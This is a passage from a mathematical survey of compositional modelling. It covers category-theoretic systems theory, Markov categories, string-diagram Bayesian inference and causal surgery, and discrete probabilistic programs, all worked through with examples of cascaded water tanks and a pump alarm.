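Libkind and Myers connect two counters in this way. Each counter holds one bit, which it flips when its input is 1 and keeps when its input is 0. The lens sends the outer input to counter 1 and the output of counter 1 to counter 2. While the outer input stays at 1, the pair counts modulo 4, with counter 2 as the twos digit. They call the result a mod 4 counter, but this is not quite accurate, because counter 2 keeps flipping if the outer input drops to 0 while counter 1 holds a 1.

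A differential equation can replace the update function, giving a rate of change instead of a next state. The cascade's two tanks then look like this:

```
upper tank:   output o1 = 0.5 h1      dh1/dt = i1 - 0.5 h1
lower tank:   output o2 = h2          dh2/dt = i2 - 0.25 h2
```

Side by side, they form a single system with state (h1, h2), inputs (i1, i2) and outputs (o1, o2), in which the tanks don't interact. The lens for the cascade exposes only the lower level, sends the outer inflow u to the upper tank and sends the upper tank's outflow to the lower one:

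```
f(o1, o2) = o2
f#(u; o1, o2) = (u, o1)
```

To compute the composite, substitute the readouts into the lens. The outer output is f(0.5 h1, h2) = h2, and the inner inputs are f#(u; 0.5 h1, h2) = (u, 0.5 h1). Putting these inputs into the two equations gives

```
dh1/dt = u - 0.5 h1
dh2/dt = 0.5 h1 - 0.25 h2
```

which is the original world model. The lens contains no numbers and would connect any other pair of devices with the same interfaces.

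Because the readout depends only on the state, any output can feed any input, even in a loop, without creating equations that have to be solved simultaneously. The index reduction that Modelica compilers perform never arises. The price is that the two-way pipe isn't a Moore machine with the levels as inputs, since its flow responds to them instantly. A modeller can put it into the lens instead. Take two bare tanks with dh/dt = i and output h, and let

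```
f#(u; h1, h2) = (u - 0.5 (h1 - h2),  0.5 (h1 - h2) - 0.25 h2)
```

This gives the right equations, but it moves both the pipe and the drain into the connection. Libkind and Myers note that unrestricted lenses do more than compose systems, and restrict them to what they call free interactions. These can copy, discard and reroute values but not calculate with them, and they are exactly the directed wiring diagrams. A modeller who wants delays or formulas on the wires can add them explicitly.

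### Maps between systems

Libkind and Myers's double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS, adds the missing maps. A systems theory in this framework specifies six kinds of thing:

| Kind | Example with the tanks |
|---|---|
| Interface | one inflow and one visible level |
| System | a tank with its equation |
| Interaction | the lens for the cascade |
| Map of interfaces | a choice of inflow and output for every moment |
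| Map of systems | a solution of a tank's equation |
| Map of interactions | a match between histories at the inner and outer interfaces |

The interfaces and interactions form a double category, whose two kinds of arrow are interactions and maps of interfaces. Each map of interactions fills a square with interactions on one pair of opposite sides and maps of interfaces on the other. Composing a system with an interaction gives another system, and composing a map of systems with a map of interactions likewise gives another map of systems. Libkind and Myers call this structure a module of systems, because interactions act on systems much as numbers act on vectors by scaling them.

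A solution is a map from a clock. The clock is the system dt/dt = 1, which displays the time and has no choice of input. A map from it to the upper tank assigns a level to each time, along with an inflow and an outflow. It must respect the readout and the rate of change. For a full inflow into an empty tank, the map is

```
h1(t) = 2 (1 - e^(-t/2))      inflow 1      outflow 1 - e^(-t/2)
```

The clock and the tank have different interfaces, so a framework whose maps must leave the interface unchanged can't express this solution. According to Libkind and Myers, an earlier extension of operad algebras had that limitation. When the lower tank takes the upper tank's outflow as input, its solution is h2(t) = 4(1 - e^(-t/4))². The two tanks' solutions agree on the flow between them, so they combine into a solution for the cascade.

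Maps can also discard detail. If the drain of the two-way plant is plugged, whatever leaves tank 1 through the pipe enters tank 2, so the sum of the two levels, w, satisfies dw/dt = u. Adding the levels is therefore a map from the plant, which shows two levels, to a single vessel that shows one. This kind of map is called a coarse-graining. When the drain is open, the sum no longer defines a map. Levels of 3 and 1 metres have the same total as levels of 1 and 3 metres, but outflow lowers the total by 0.25 metres per minute in the first case and by 0.75 in the second.

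In a simulation, one machine reproduces another's behaviour. A mod 4 counter simulates a one-bit counter if we look only at whether its number is even or odd, which maps its four possible outputs to two. Some proofs of safety or stability are also maps, including Lyapunov functions, which behave like an energy that never increases.

### What a doctrine supplies

Libkind and Myers use "doctrine" to mean a formula that builds a whole systems theory from a smaller amount of data. The port-plugging doctrine starts from a category with finite colimits, which allow one to glue objects together, while the variable-sharing doctrine starts from a category with finite limits, which allow one to impose constraints jointly.

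The doctrine of generalised Moore machines needs what Libkind and Myers call a tangency. This consists of a notion of state space, a notion of a family of spaces that varies over a state space, and a rule that assigns to each state the changes possible there. If the possible changes are velocities, the systems are differential equations. If they are next states, the systems are deterministic machines, and if they are sets of next states, the systems are nondeterministic machines. Probability distributions over next states give partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the state changes randomly in response to actions and is only partly visible. The available inputs can also depend on the output. For example, a tank that shows "full" might accept no more inflow.

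A suitable translation between two sets of data produces a translation between their theories, and this translation respects composition. Libkind and Myers give the example of Euler's method, which replaces a differential equation with steps of fixed length. Applying the method to each tank and then connecting the results gives the same machine as connecting the tanks first and then applying the method. Co-simulation with exact solvers lacks this property, which is why the levels it gave for the two-way tanks differed from those of the coupled equations. But the property doesn't make Euler's method accurate. With a two-minute step, the computed levels of the two-way tanks diverge in either order, and their swings grow by about 28 per cent per step. Libkind and Myers expect the more accurate Runge-Kutta method to fit the same scheme but don't prove it.

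### A compositionality theorem in full

Baez proves a compositionality theorem for the steady states of open differential equations. Such a theorem derives a fact about the whole from facts about its parts.

Let F be an open system with state x, whose equation without outside influence is dx/dt = v(x). It has a left interface X and a right interface Y, and each port is attached to a variable. With inflows I at X and outflows O at Y, the equation becomes

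```
dx/dt = v(x) + I - O
```

where each flow affects the variable at its port. A steady state has x, I and O constant, so v(x) + I - O = 0. The black box of F, written B(F), is the set of all combinations of values and flows at the two interfaces that occur in some steady state. It is a relation between what happens at X and what happens at Y.

The theorem is that B is a symmetric monoidal double functor from open dynamical systems to relations. If F is a system from X to Y and G is a system from Y to Z, then B(F followed by G) equals B(F) followed by B(G), where composing the relations requires the values and flows at Y to match. B also sends two systems side by side to the product of their black boxes, an ideal connection to the identity relation, and maps of systems to maps of relations.

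The main step of the proof is short. Suppose F and G have steady states with the same values at Y, and the outflow O of F is the inflow of G. In the composite, each shared variable changes at the sum of the two rates. The terms -O and +O cancel, so the combined state is steady. Conversely, suppose the composite is steady. At each shared variable, the contributions from F and G sum to zero, so any surplus on F's side exactly covers the deficit on G's. Taking O to be that surplus makes both parts steady. (This assumes that the ports in Y are attached to distinct variables, but the theorem holds without that restriction.)

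For the two-way plant, let F be the two tanks with their pipe, and G the drain. The black boxes are

```
B(F):   inflow = outflow = 0.5 (h1 - h2)
B(G):   inflow = 0.25 h2
```

Matching the flow at tank 2 gives h2 = 4I and h1 = 6I, where I is the inflow to tank 1. A full inflow therefore gives 6 metres in tank 1 and 4 metres in tank 2, as before, but no one had to write equations for the whole plant. Unlike the functor that composed settling levels in the cascade, this functor doesn't need a one-way connection. It doesn't show whether a system reaches its steady state, and the three-minute co-simulation never reached one.

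Machines connected from output to input have a similar theorem, which gives its title to *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic* (2015). For each input i and output o, count the states that stay fixed under i and display o. The one-bit counter gives this matrix:

```
            output 0    output 1
input 0        1           1
input 1        0           0
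```

Feeding one counter into another corresponds to multiplying the matrix by itself, which gives the same matrix. So with the input at 0, only two of the pair's four states are steady, although each counter alone would hold either bit. In the other two states, counter 1 holds a 1, which keeps counter 2 flipping. *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Myers, 2020) extends matrix arithmetic to trajectories and periodic orbits, using the fact that all of these are maps out of some fixed system such as the clock.

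For some properties, such as which states an open Petri net can reach, combining the results for the parts gives only some of the results for the whole.

### Many languages on one base

DOTS does not specify how people write their models down, and software for each modelling language could easily end up with its own editor, checker and search tools. A double theory is a small double category that describes a modelling language's types of object, types of arrow and operations. A model assigns actual objects and arrows to these types. Patterson and Michael Lambert developed the idea, and Patterson presented it at the Second Virtual Workshop on Double Categories (2024). The modelling tool CatColab is based on the hypothesis that one practical editor can serve many languages if it takes the double theory as a parameter.

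Causal loop diagrams, which show which quantities raise or lower others, have a very small double theory. It has one type of object and two types of arrow, positive and negative, and two negatives compose to a positive. In a draining tank, a higher level raises the outflow and a higher outflow lowers the level, so the loop is negative, or balancing. Every balancing loop in a model is a map into that model from one fixed small model, so a program that searches for maps can find feedback loops without special code for them.

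This treatment relies on arrows that compose. An influence on an influence is again an influence, but differential equations don't work like that. In a row of three tanks, the level of tank 1 contributes to the rate of change in tank 2, and the level of tank 2 to that in tank 3, yet tank 1 contributes nothing directly to tank 3. Patterson (2026), in *Set-theoretic models of double theories*, accepts that many scientific models can't usefully be categories and proposes a small change to the definitions. Theories no longer have to include identity arrows, and their models can be plain sets of variables and terms. A system of polynomial equations is then a set of state variables with a list of contributions, each from some variables to one variable. For the cascade, the list is

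```
(nothing) → h1     coefficient u
h1 → h1            coefficient -0.5
h1 → h2            coefficient  0.5
h2 → h2            coefficient -0.25
```

Merging variables in two such lists corresponds to adding right-hand sides, as in Baez's construction. The coefficients are free parameters that belong to the interpretation and not to the model, so 0.5 and -0.5 need not match, and changing only one of them could create water. Patterson's theory of stock-flow diagrams builds conservation into the model by giving each flow an upstream stock, a downstream stock and a single rate, which it subtracts from the upstream stock and adds to the downstream one.

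A common base should also make it easier to translate between languages. Baez proves that translating two open Petri nets with rates into open differential equations and then gluing the equations gives the same result as gluing the nets first and then translating. A general recipe helps with such proofs, but each translation still needs its own data and checks. Patterson sketches a more automatic method, in which a larger theory contains both languages and some "builder" operations. For example, one builder creates a state variable for every vertex of a graph, and another creates an interaction term for every edge. The software moves a graph into the larger theory, applies the builders and keeps only the resulting differential equations, in this case Lotka-Volterra equations like those for predators and prey. According to Patterson, nobody has yet studied this kind of migration theoretically.

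### How much the framework proves

Once a kind of system meets the conditions of a doctrine, several properties follow automatically. Composites don't depend on how the parts are grouped, systems can run in parallel, and maps compose along interactions. This is useful mainly because these properties are tedious to check by hand. The foundations have already needed one repair, because Myers's 2020 paper treated certain double categories as strict, meaning that regrouping gives identical results, when the results are only isomorphic. Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026), in *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, acknowledge the mistake and develop the structure that the paper should have used. Libkind and Myers had already fixed the problem in another way, and Lambert and colleagues construct translations in both directions between the two kinds of structure. It is conjectured,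 but not yet proved, that these translations undo each other.

Someone still has to show that a given kind of system meets the conditions, which can be hard even for familiar kinds. Baez uses decorated cospans for differential equations because the simpler structured cospans don't seem to work, but the available argument rules out only one way of constructing the structured ones. As a workaround, Baez suggests using equations that depend linearly on a set of named parameters, which do fit structured cospans.

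DOTS can describe and connect random systems, but their trajectories are harder to define because a probability distribution at each moment is not enough. Suppose a tank's level is equally likely to be 1 or 3 metres at noon, and again at one o'clock. The chance that it is above 2 metres at one or both of those times is one half if the level never changes, but 1 if it always switches. The distribution at each time is the same in both cases, so a trajectory has to include the joint distribution over different times.

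*Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Wang, 2025) builds a theory with such trajectories. The construction needs a third direction of arrows to restrict a trajectory to part of its time span, and it treats randomness as an extra input to an otherwise deterministic update. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) addresses the same problem.

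Connecting two random systems also requires an assumption that connecting deterministic ones doesn't. If one joint distribution covers the upper tank and the flow between the tanks, and another covers that flow and the lower tank, many distributions for the whole cascade are compatible with both. Wang chooses the one in which the two tanks are independent once the flow is known. This choice is reasonable if the flow is the only link between them. If a heatwave evaporates water from both tanks, the modeller has to include the temperature as a shared variable, or the composite will give the wrong probability of an overflow.

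## How do string diagrams represent probabilistic models?

A box in a string diagram can stand for a random process instead of a function. Such a process, called a Markov kernel, assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs. Two extra symbols, one for copying a value and one for discarding it, are enough to draw Bayesian networks and to update beliefs on evidence. We can also use them to state precisely the assumption that joined the random tanks, which is that the tanks are independent once the flow between them is known.

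### Boxes with random outputs

Suppose a pump supplies the cascade and is faulty on any given day with probability 0.01. An alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if the pump is faulty and 0.05 if it is working. The alarm is a Markov kernel from the pump's state to a signal. For a kernel f, f(y|x) denotes the probability of output y given input x. When the sets of inputs and outputs are finite, these probabilities form a matrix, here with one column for each input, and each column sums to 1. The pump has no input, so its matrix is a single column.

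To run f and then g, add up the ways of getting from x to z through each intermediate value y:

```
(f then g)(z|x) = sum over y of  g(z|y) f(y|x)
```

This is matrix multiplication. For the pump followed by the alarm, it gives

```
           faulty  working
sounds   [  0.95    0.05  ]   [ 0.01 ]   [ 0.059 ]
silent   [  0.05    0.95  ] × [ 0.99 ] = [ 0.941 ]
```

so the alarm sounds on 5.9 per cent of days. Boxes in parallel act independently, and their probabilities multiply.

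A water level can take infinitely many values, which no matrix can list. Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, gives the general version. A kernel assigns a probability to each set T of outputs (or at least to each set regular enough to have one), and an integral replaces the sum:

```
(f then g)(T|x) = ∫ g(T|y) f(dy|x)
```

In Gaussian models, each arrow multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds independent Gaussian noise, so two arrows can be composed by combining their matrices, means and covariances, without working out the integral. Suppose the upper tank passes on a steady inflow u with an error of standard deviation 0.1 metres per minute. The lower tank's level settles at 4 times the flow it receives, and a gauge reads that level with an error of standard deviation 0.3 metres. The gauge reading then has mean 4u and variance 4² × 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.25, so its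 standard deviation is 0.5 metres.

### Copying and discarding

A Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category in which every wire can split into two copies or come to an end. Fritz introduced the name, building on work by Golubtsov and by Cho and Jacobs. Copying and discarding have to satisfy these equations:

```
copy, then discard either copy    =  plain wire
copy, then swap the copies        =  copy
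copy, then copy the first copy    =  copy, then copy the second copy
any box, then discard its output  =  discard its input
```

In addition, copying or discarding a pair of wires has to mean doing the same to each wire separately.

The fourth equation makes discarding natural, meaning that discarding a box's output is the same as discarding its input. For matrices, it holds because each column sums to 1. In a model, it lets an engineer erase any box whose output nobody uses.

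Applying a box and then copying its output generally differs from copying the input and then applying the same box to each copy. For example, copying the result of one fair coin flip gives two heads or two tails, each with probability 1/2, while flipping two fair coins gives each of the four combinations with probability 1/4. If the two diagrams were always equal, the distributions of the separate outputs would determine every joint distribution, and a model couldn't contain any correlations.

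Copying a box's output is equivalent to running the box twice on the same input exactly when the box is deterministic. In the finite case, the probability that both copies show a given output y is f(y|x) if the output is copied and f(y|x)² if the box is run twice. A number equals its own square only if it is 0 or 1, so the two agree only when every output is either certain or impossible. Fritz defines deterministic arrows in any Markov category by this equation. In the Gaussian case, they are the arrows whose noise has zero covariance.

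For the pump, this is the difference between one alarm wired to two displays and two separate alarms. While the pump is working, the single alarm shows a false alarm on both displays with probability 0.05, whereas two alarms that err independently both sound with probability 0.0025. An engineer who uses the second diagram to model the first setup will underestimate the rate of double false alarms by a factor of 20.

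### Bayesian networks as diagrams

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which arrows lead into each variable from those it directly depends on, along with a table of its probabilities for each combination of their values. To turn the network into a string diagram, draw a box for each table and a wire for each variable. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, point out that the main difference is that string diagrams show copying explicitly. The pump and its alarm form a network with two variables:

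```
          ┌────────────────── state
[ pump ]──●
          └───[ alarm ]────── signal
```

The dot is a copy. One copy of the pump's state leaves the diagram and the other goes into the alarm, so the diagram as a whole stands for the joint distribution of state and signal:

| | faulty | working | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sounds | 0.0095 | 0.0495 | 0.059 |
| silent | 0.0005 | 0.9405 | 0.941 |

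Discarding the state wire leaves the totals on the right, which equal the matrix product above. Statisticians call these totals a marginal distribution.

### From the alarm back to the pump

The diagram first generates the state and then generates a signal from it. A Markov category has conditionals if every joint distribution can be split up like this in either order, into the distribution of one variable, a copy, and a kernel from that variable to the other. This splitting is also known as disintegration. In the opposite order, the same joint distribution looks like this:

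```
                     ┌───[ diagnosis ]─── state
[ pump ]──[ alarm ]──●
                     └─────────────────── signal
```

The diagnosis box is the Bayesian inverse of the alarm, relative to the pump's distribution. It takes a signal and returns a distribution over states. Since both diagrams stand for the same joint distribution, they must agree on the probability that the pump is faulty and the alarm sounds. The first gives 0.01 × 0.95. The second gives 0.059 times the unknown probability in the diagnosis box, so

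```
diagnosis(faulty|sounds) = 0.0095 / 0.059 = 0.161
```

The matrix calculation finds all four entries at once by dividing each row of the joint table by its total. The row for "sounds" becomes 0.161 and 0.839, and the row for "silent" becomes 0.0005 and 0.9995. So even when the alarm sounds, the pump is probably working, because faults are rare, which leaves many more days on which a false alarm can occur.

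The general equation is Bayes' law, P(x|y) P(y) = P(y|x) P(x). *A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (Piedeleu, Torres-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) points out that this equation doesn't always determine the inverse. Two inverses can differ, but only on inputs of probability zero. If the alarm could never be silent, the diagnosis for silence could be anything, because that part of the box would never run.

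Whether conditionals exist at all depends on the category. Fritz gives the answer for the main examples, including arrows that have further inputs:

| Kind of model | Arrows | Do conditionals always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite sets | matrices whose columns sum to 1 | yes |
| Gaussian | a linear map plus Gaussian noise | yes |
| Standard Borel spaces | Markov kernels | yes |
| All measurable spaces | Markov kernels | no |

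Standard Borel spaces include the real line and countable lists of real numbers, so the exception in the last row rarely matters to an engineer. The gauge on the lower tank illustrates the Gaussian case. When u is 1, the level has mean 4 metres and standard deviation 0.4, and the gauge adds an error with standard deviation 0.3. If the gauge reads 4.5, the inverse gives a level with mean 4.32 and standard deviation 0.24. The diagram is the same as for the pump, but the calculation inside the boxes is different.

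The shape of a diagram can also express conditional independence. Two outputs X and Y of a box are independent given its input Z if the box equals a copy of Z followed by two separate boxes, one producing X and the other Y. Two separate alarms on one pump have this shape. If both sound, the probability of a fault is 0.009025/0.0115, or about 0.785. If one alarm instead feeds two displays and both light up, the probability stays at 0.161. If the two alarms share a power supply that can fail, the diagram needs a wire from the supply into both alarm boxes, for the same reason that the heatwave's temperature had to be a shared variable.

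The string diagram for the joined random tanks has the same shape. It copies the flow between the tanks, then samples the rest of each tank's behaviour separately given that flow. The resulting joint distribution is called a conditional product, and Fritz shows that one exists in every Markov category with conditionals.

### Observations that can fail

A program can also include an observation as a step. It can generate a state and a signal, and continue only if the signal is "sounds". An ordinary Markov category has no arrow for this step, because the step would have no output on 94.1 per cent of days. Jacobs and colleagues use partial Markov categories, which Di Lavore and Román introduced for this purpose. In these categories, the probabilities in a column may sum to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of failure. A new symbol, the comparator, takes two inputs, passes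 the value on if they are equal and fails otherwise.

Comparing the alarm's signal with the constant "sounds" leaves 0.0095 for a faulty pump and 0.0495 for a working one. These sum to 0.059, the probability of the evidence, and dividing 0.0095 by 0.059 gives 0.161 again. Discarding is no longer natural, because a box that contains an observation affects the rest of the model even if nobody uses its output.

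Dividing by the total is called normalisation, and doing it to one part of a diagram before combining it with the rest can give wrong results. Suppose box A takes the pump's state, runs the alarm, observes that it sounds and outputs "sounds". Box B ignores its input and always outputs "sounds". If we normalise the output separately for each input, the boxes look equal because both give "sounds" with probability 1. But if we feed each box a copy of the pump's state, A raises the probability of a fault from 0.01 to 0.161, while B leaves it unchanged. Piedeleu and colleagues avoid this problem by treating two boxes as equal only if one is a constant multiple of the other, with the same constant for every input. Before normalisation, A gives 0.95 for a faulty pump and 0.05 for a working one, whereas B gives 1 for both, so they count as different.

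Jacobs and colleagues instead normalise separately for each input but mark the affected part of the diagram with a shaded box. Earlier work had rules for moving ordinary boxes out of the shading and for merging nested shaded boxes. Jacobs and colleagues add a rule for removing the shading altogether. When a diagram generates a random value, copies it, and conditions on one copy being equal to an input x, the other copy must also be x, so a plain wire can replace the whole construction. The replacement requires full support, meaning that every value has positive probability, because conditioning on an impossible value is undefined.

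These rules turn a finished network into a box that accepts evidence. In one example, a fault tree, a gate fails if either of two parts fails, and the parts fail with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3. Learning that the gate has failed raises the probability for the second part from 1/3 to 1/2, and the system then fails with probability 1/8. If the gate hasn't failed, the system can't fail either. Jacobs and colleagues also apply the rules to a well-known network for diagnosing sick infants. They derive a box that takes one finding about hypoxia and one about carbon dioxide, and returns a distribution over oxygen levels in the lower body. Its six rows match the results of six separate queries in a standard software library. The full box also shows that the carbon dioxide finding makes almost no difference to the result.

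Jacobs and colleagues did these derivations by hand and list automation as future work. Their calculus covers only discrete probability. One of its assumptions about comparators fails for standard Borel spaces, where an exact reading such as 4.5 metres can have probability zero.

### Cutting a wire

Suppose a technician presses a test button that makes the alarm sound whatever the state of the pump. The signal is "sounds", as before, but it is no longer evidence of a fault. The causality literature calls this an intervention. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi represent it as surgery on the string diagram, which removes the process that normally sets a variable and puts the chosen value in its place:

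```
          ┌────────────────── state
[ pump ]──●
          └───[ alarm ]──|         [ sounds ]────── signal
```

The vertical bar discards the alarm's own output. A box whose output is discarded can be erased, and a copy with one discarded branch is a plain wire. That leaves the pump connected directly to the state wire, so the probability of a fault is still 0.01. The argument uses only two of the equations for copying and discarding, so it holds in every Markov category. For instance, forcing the gauge to read 4.5 metres gives no information about the water.

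Surgery is harder when the model contains boxes that nobody can measure. Jacobs and colleagues rework an example from Judea Pearl in which genes may influence both smoking and cancer, and smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs. The illustrative data cover smoking, tar and cancer but not genes. In these data, 68 per cent of smokers and 19 per cent of non-smokers have cancer, but genes could explain part of that gap. Surgery cuts the connection from genes to smoking. By rewriting the diagram, Jacobs and colleagues express the result entirely in terms of quantities that the data provide:

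```
P(cancer | forced to smoke) =
    sum over t of  P(t | smoker) × [ sum over s of  P(s) P(cancer | s, t) ]
```

Here t is tar or no tar, and s is smoker or non-smoker. Forcing everyone to smoke gives a cancer rate of 54 per cent, and forcing nobody to smoke gives 25 per cent, so the causal effect is smaller than the raw gap between smokers and non-smokers. The derivation again needs full support. If all smokers and no non-smokers had tar in their lungs, the data would contain no smokers without tar, and the formula could not be evaluated.

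Counterfactual questions, such as the one in Dalrymple's injury specification, concern what would have happened in a particular case. To answer them, Jacobs and colleagues separate each random box into a deterministic function and a source of noise. They draw the functions twice, once for the actual world and once for the alternative, and connect both copies to the same noise. In a medical example, they find a probability of 1/46, or about 2 per cent, that a patient who died without treatment would have survived with it.

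Fritz shows that the noise in finite and Gaussian models can always be separated out, but there can be several ways to do it. Suppose the alarm sounded while the pump was working, and we want to know whether it would have sounded if the pump had been faulty. If the alarm draws one random number between 0 and 1 and sounds when the number is below 0.05 for a working pump or below 0.95 for a faulty one, it would certainly have sounded. If it draws a separate number for each state of the pump, the probability is 0.95. Both mechanisms have the same matrix, so no number of observed days could distinguish them. A certificate for a counterfactual specification therefore also depends on assumptions about mechanisms.

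### Complete sets of equations

Two different diagrams can represent the same distribution. For example, John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one is to flip the biased coin twice, start again if the results match, and otherwise keep the first result. If heads has probability p, then heads-tails and tails-heads both have probability p(1 - p), so the method gives heads with probability 1/2 for any p strictly between 0 and 1. As a program with two flips and an observation, the method is equivalent to a single fair flip.

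The general laws of string diagrams can't prove this, because they concern only how boxes connect. Piedeleu and colleagues add equations for the boxes themselves. A set of equations is sound if every equality that follows from it is true of the distributions. It is complete if, whenever two diagrams have the same meaning, applying the equations one step at a time can turn one into the other.

Piedeleu and colleagues prove two completeness theorems. The first covers diagrams built from AND gates, NOT gates, copying, discarding and biased coin flips. Two such diagrams can be proved equal exactly when they have the same matrix of probabilities, and every matrix of probabilities whose inputs and outputs are lists of bits has a diagram. The second theorem adds the comparator, which allows diagrams to express observations. Two of these diagrams can be proved equal exactly when their matrices agree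 up to a constant positive factor. Two programs without inputs can therefore be proved equal exactly when they define the same distribution or both always fail.

The proof of the first theorem is a procedure that rewrites any diagram into a normal form. With one output, the normal form is a table with a probability for each combination of inputs. With several outputs, the procedure generates the first from its marginal distribution, the second conditional on the first, and so on. Most of the rewriting uses one axiom, which reverses the order in which a diagram generates two variables. This is the step that produced the diagnosis box. Piedeleu and colleagues prove the second theorem by bending all the inputs round to become outputs and then eliminating the comparators one at a time.

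Soundness means that a proof accepted by a proof checker can be trusted. The checker would only have to compare each step with a short list of equations and do some exact arithmetic. Completeness means that every true equality can be proved from that list, though the proof may be long. The table for a box with 20 inputs has more than a million rows, and computing probabilities for programs of this kind is PSPACE-hard. However, *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs, via String Diagram Algebraisation* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for programs with simple enough wiring.

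The theorems also concern equality between programs, whereas most safety specifications are bounds. To show that the probability of an overflow is at most 0.001, one would prove that the program equals a single coin flip with some probability p and then check that p is at most 0.001. Proving that two programs are approximately equal would often be enough, and Piedeleu and colleagues name equations with an error margin as a next step. Variables with more than two values can be encoded in bits, but a continuous water level must first be divided into a finite number of bands, and bounding the resulting error requires a separate proof.

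### Drawing a choice

In a string diagram, every box runs, so a circuit for "if the pump is faulty, use the reserve tank, otherwise use the main tank" computes both results and then selects one. Bonchi and Cioffo (2026), in *Convex Biproducts, Stochastic Matrices and Tape Diagrams*, study tape diagrams, a notation in which only one branch runs. A tape diagram is a string diagram whose wires are tapes with ordinary string diagrams drawn inside them. Boxes stacked vertically within a tape run in parallel, while tapes stacked vertically are alternatives. A tape can split so that control passes to the upper branch with probability p and to the lower one with probability 1 - p.

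Bonchi and Cioffo prove that tape diagrams correspond exactly to stochastic matrices whose entries are weighted mixtures of string diagrams. If a plant runs on its reserve tank with probability 0.01, the matrix has the single entry

```
0.01 · [ reserve tank ]  +  0.99 · [ main tank ]
```

and a plant with several entry and exit points has a row for each exit and a column for each entry. Joining tapes end to end multiplies their matrices, with string diagrams composing where numbers would normally multiply. The columns may sum to less than 1, as they do for observations.

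The correspondence holds for tapes over any category of string diagrams, not only for circuits on bits. Bonchi and Cioffo use it to get another complete set of equations for the circuits of Piedeleu and colleagues. They start with complete equations for Boolean circuits that can fail but involve no chance, then add the tape equations, which handle all the probabilities, and three more equations that connect the two sets. This approach helps designers of new probabilistic languages, who can axiomatise the deterministic part first and then reuse the tape equations for probability.

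### One proof for several kinds of probability

Fritz compares working directly with measure theory, the usual foundation of probability, to programming in machine code. A proof that uses only the equations of a Markov category applies at once to finite, Gaussian and measure-theoretic models and to random processes that unfold over time. It also applies to models that list the possible outputs for each input without assigning them probabilities. Fritz proves several classical theorems of statistics this way, including Basu's theorem, which gives conditions under which two summaries of the same data are independent. Some theorems require an extra property, such as the existence of conditionals, and hold in every Markov category that has it.

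As with the doctrines of systems theory, someone must first prove that each kind of model meets the conditions. For general Markov kernels, this takes a fair amount of measure theory. Fritz also expects some definitions to change, though theorems based on the current ones will remain true.

The equations don't supply any numbers. If the false alarm rate is 0.10 instead of 0.05, the probability of a fault after an alarm falls from 0.161 to 0.088. Only records of the pump and the alarm can show which rate is right.

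The axioms also don't determine the direction of causation. Suppose the pump's state causes the alarm in one diagram, and the alarm causes the pump's state in another. The two diagrams have the same joint distribution, and the axioms make them equal, but surgery gives different results for them. Forcing the alarm to sound leaves the probability of a fault at 0.01 in the first diagram and raises it to 0.161 in the second. Engineers know that the first is right because they know how alarms work, or because they have pressed the test button and seen that the pump kept running.

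## Can probabilistic programs serve as checkable world models?

A probabilistic program makes random choices and can condition on observations, so it defines a probability distribution. In a simple program, each line corresponds to a box in a string diagram and each variable to a wire. Functions serve as submodels, with their arguments and return values as interfaces. Programs can also contain loops and pass functions as values. These features shorten models of complicated systems, but make it harder to define what the models mean and to compute probabilities from them.

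### A diagnosis, line by line

Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg give a program for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test is positive for 99 per cent of people with the disease and 2 per cent of people without it. A patient takes the test twice and gets one positive and one negative result. With more descriptive names, the program is:

```
test(sick) :=
  let hit = flip(0.99);
  let false_alarm = flip(0.02);
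  (sick and hit) or (not sick and false_alarm)

hasDisease() :=
  let x = flip(0.0001);
  let t1 = test(x);
  let t2 = test(x);
  observe(t1 and not t2);
  x
```

The expression `flip(p)` is true with probability p. The function `test` makes two flips and uses the one that matches the patient's condition, so its meaning is a matrix with one column for each input:

```
             sick   healthy
positive   [ 0.99    0.02  ]
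negative   [ 0.01    0.98  ]
```

In `hasDisease`, the first line makes the patient sick in 0.0001 of all runs. The next two lines test the patient twice, and `observe` keeps only the runs with a positive result followed by a negative one. The last line returns the patient's condition. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of runs that remain:

| Runs | sick | healthy | total |
|---|---|---|---|
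| All | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| First test positive | 0.000099 | 0.019998 | 0.020097 |
| First positive, second negative | 0.00000099 | 0.01959804 | 0.01959903 |

The last total, about 0.0196, is the acceptance probability, the probability that every observation in the program succeeds. Dividing 0.00000099 by it gives a posterior probability of about 0.00005, half the rate in the general population. The positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.99/0.02, or 49.5, but the negative result divides them by 0.98/0.01, or 98.

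Each call to `test` makes its own flips, so the two tests err independently in the program. If some other condition makes a healthy patient test positive every time, the program models the tests incorrectly, even though 0.00005 follows correctly from it.

This kind of program comes from Dice, a language that Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein (2020) present in *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs*. Its semantics assigns each expression a list of weights for its possible values, and each function a rule that gives such a list for each argument. A `let` combines these meanings with the same sum that composes Markov kernels, so the semantics is compositional.

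### Weights larger than one

In a continuous model, the probability that the gauge on the lower tank reads exactly 4.5 metres is zero, so an `observe` that keeps only exact matches would reject every run. Many languages therefore have a more general instruction, `score(w)`, which multiplies a run's weight by a non-negative number w. *Bayesian Separation Logic* (2025) defines `observe` as a score of 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The gauge's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the program can score each run by the density of that error. A run with a level of 4.5 metres gets a score of 1.33, and a run with a level of 3.9 metres gets 0.18.

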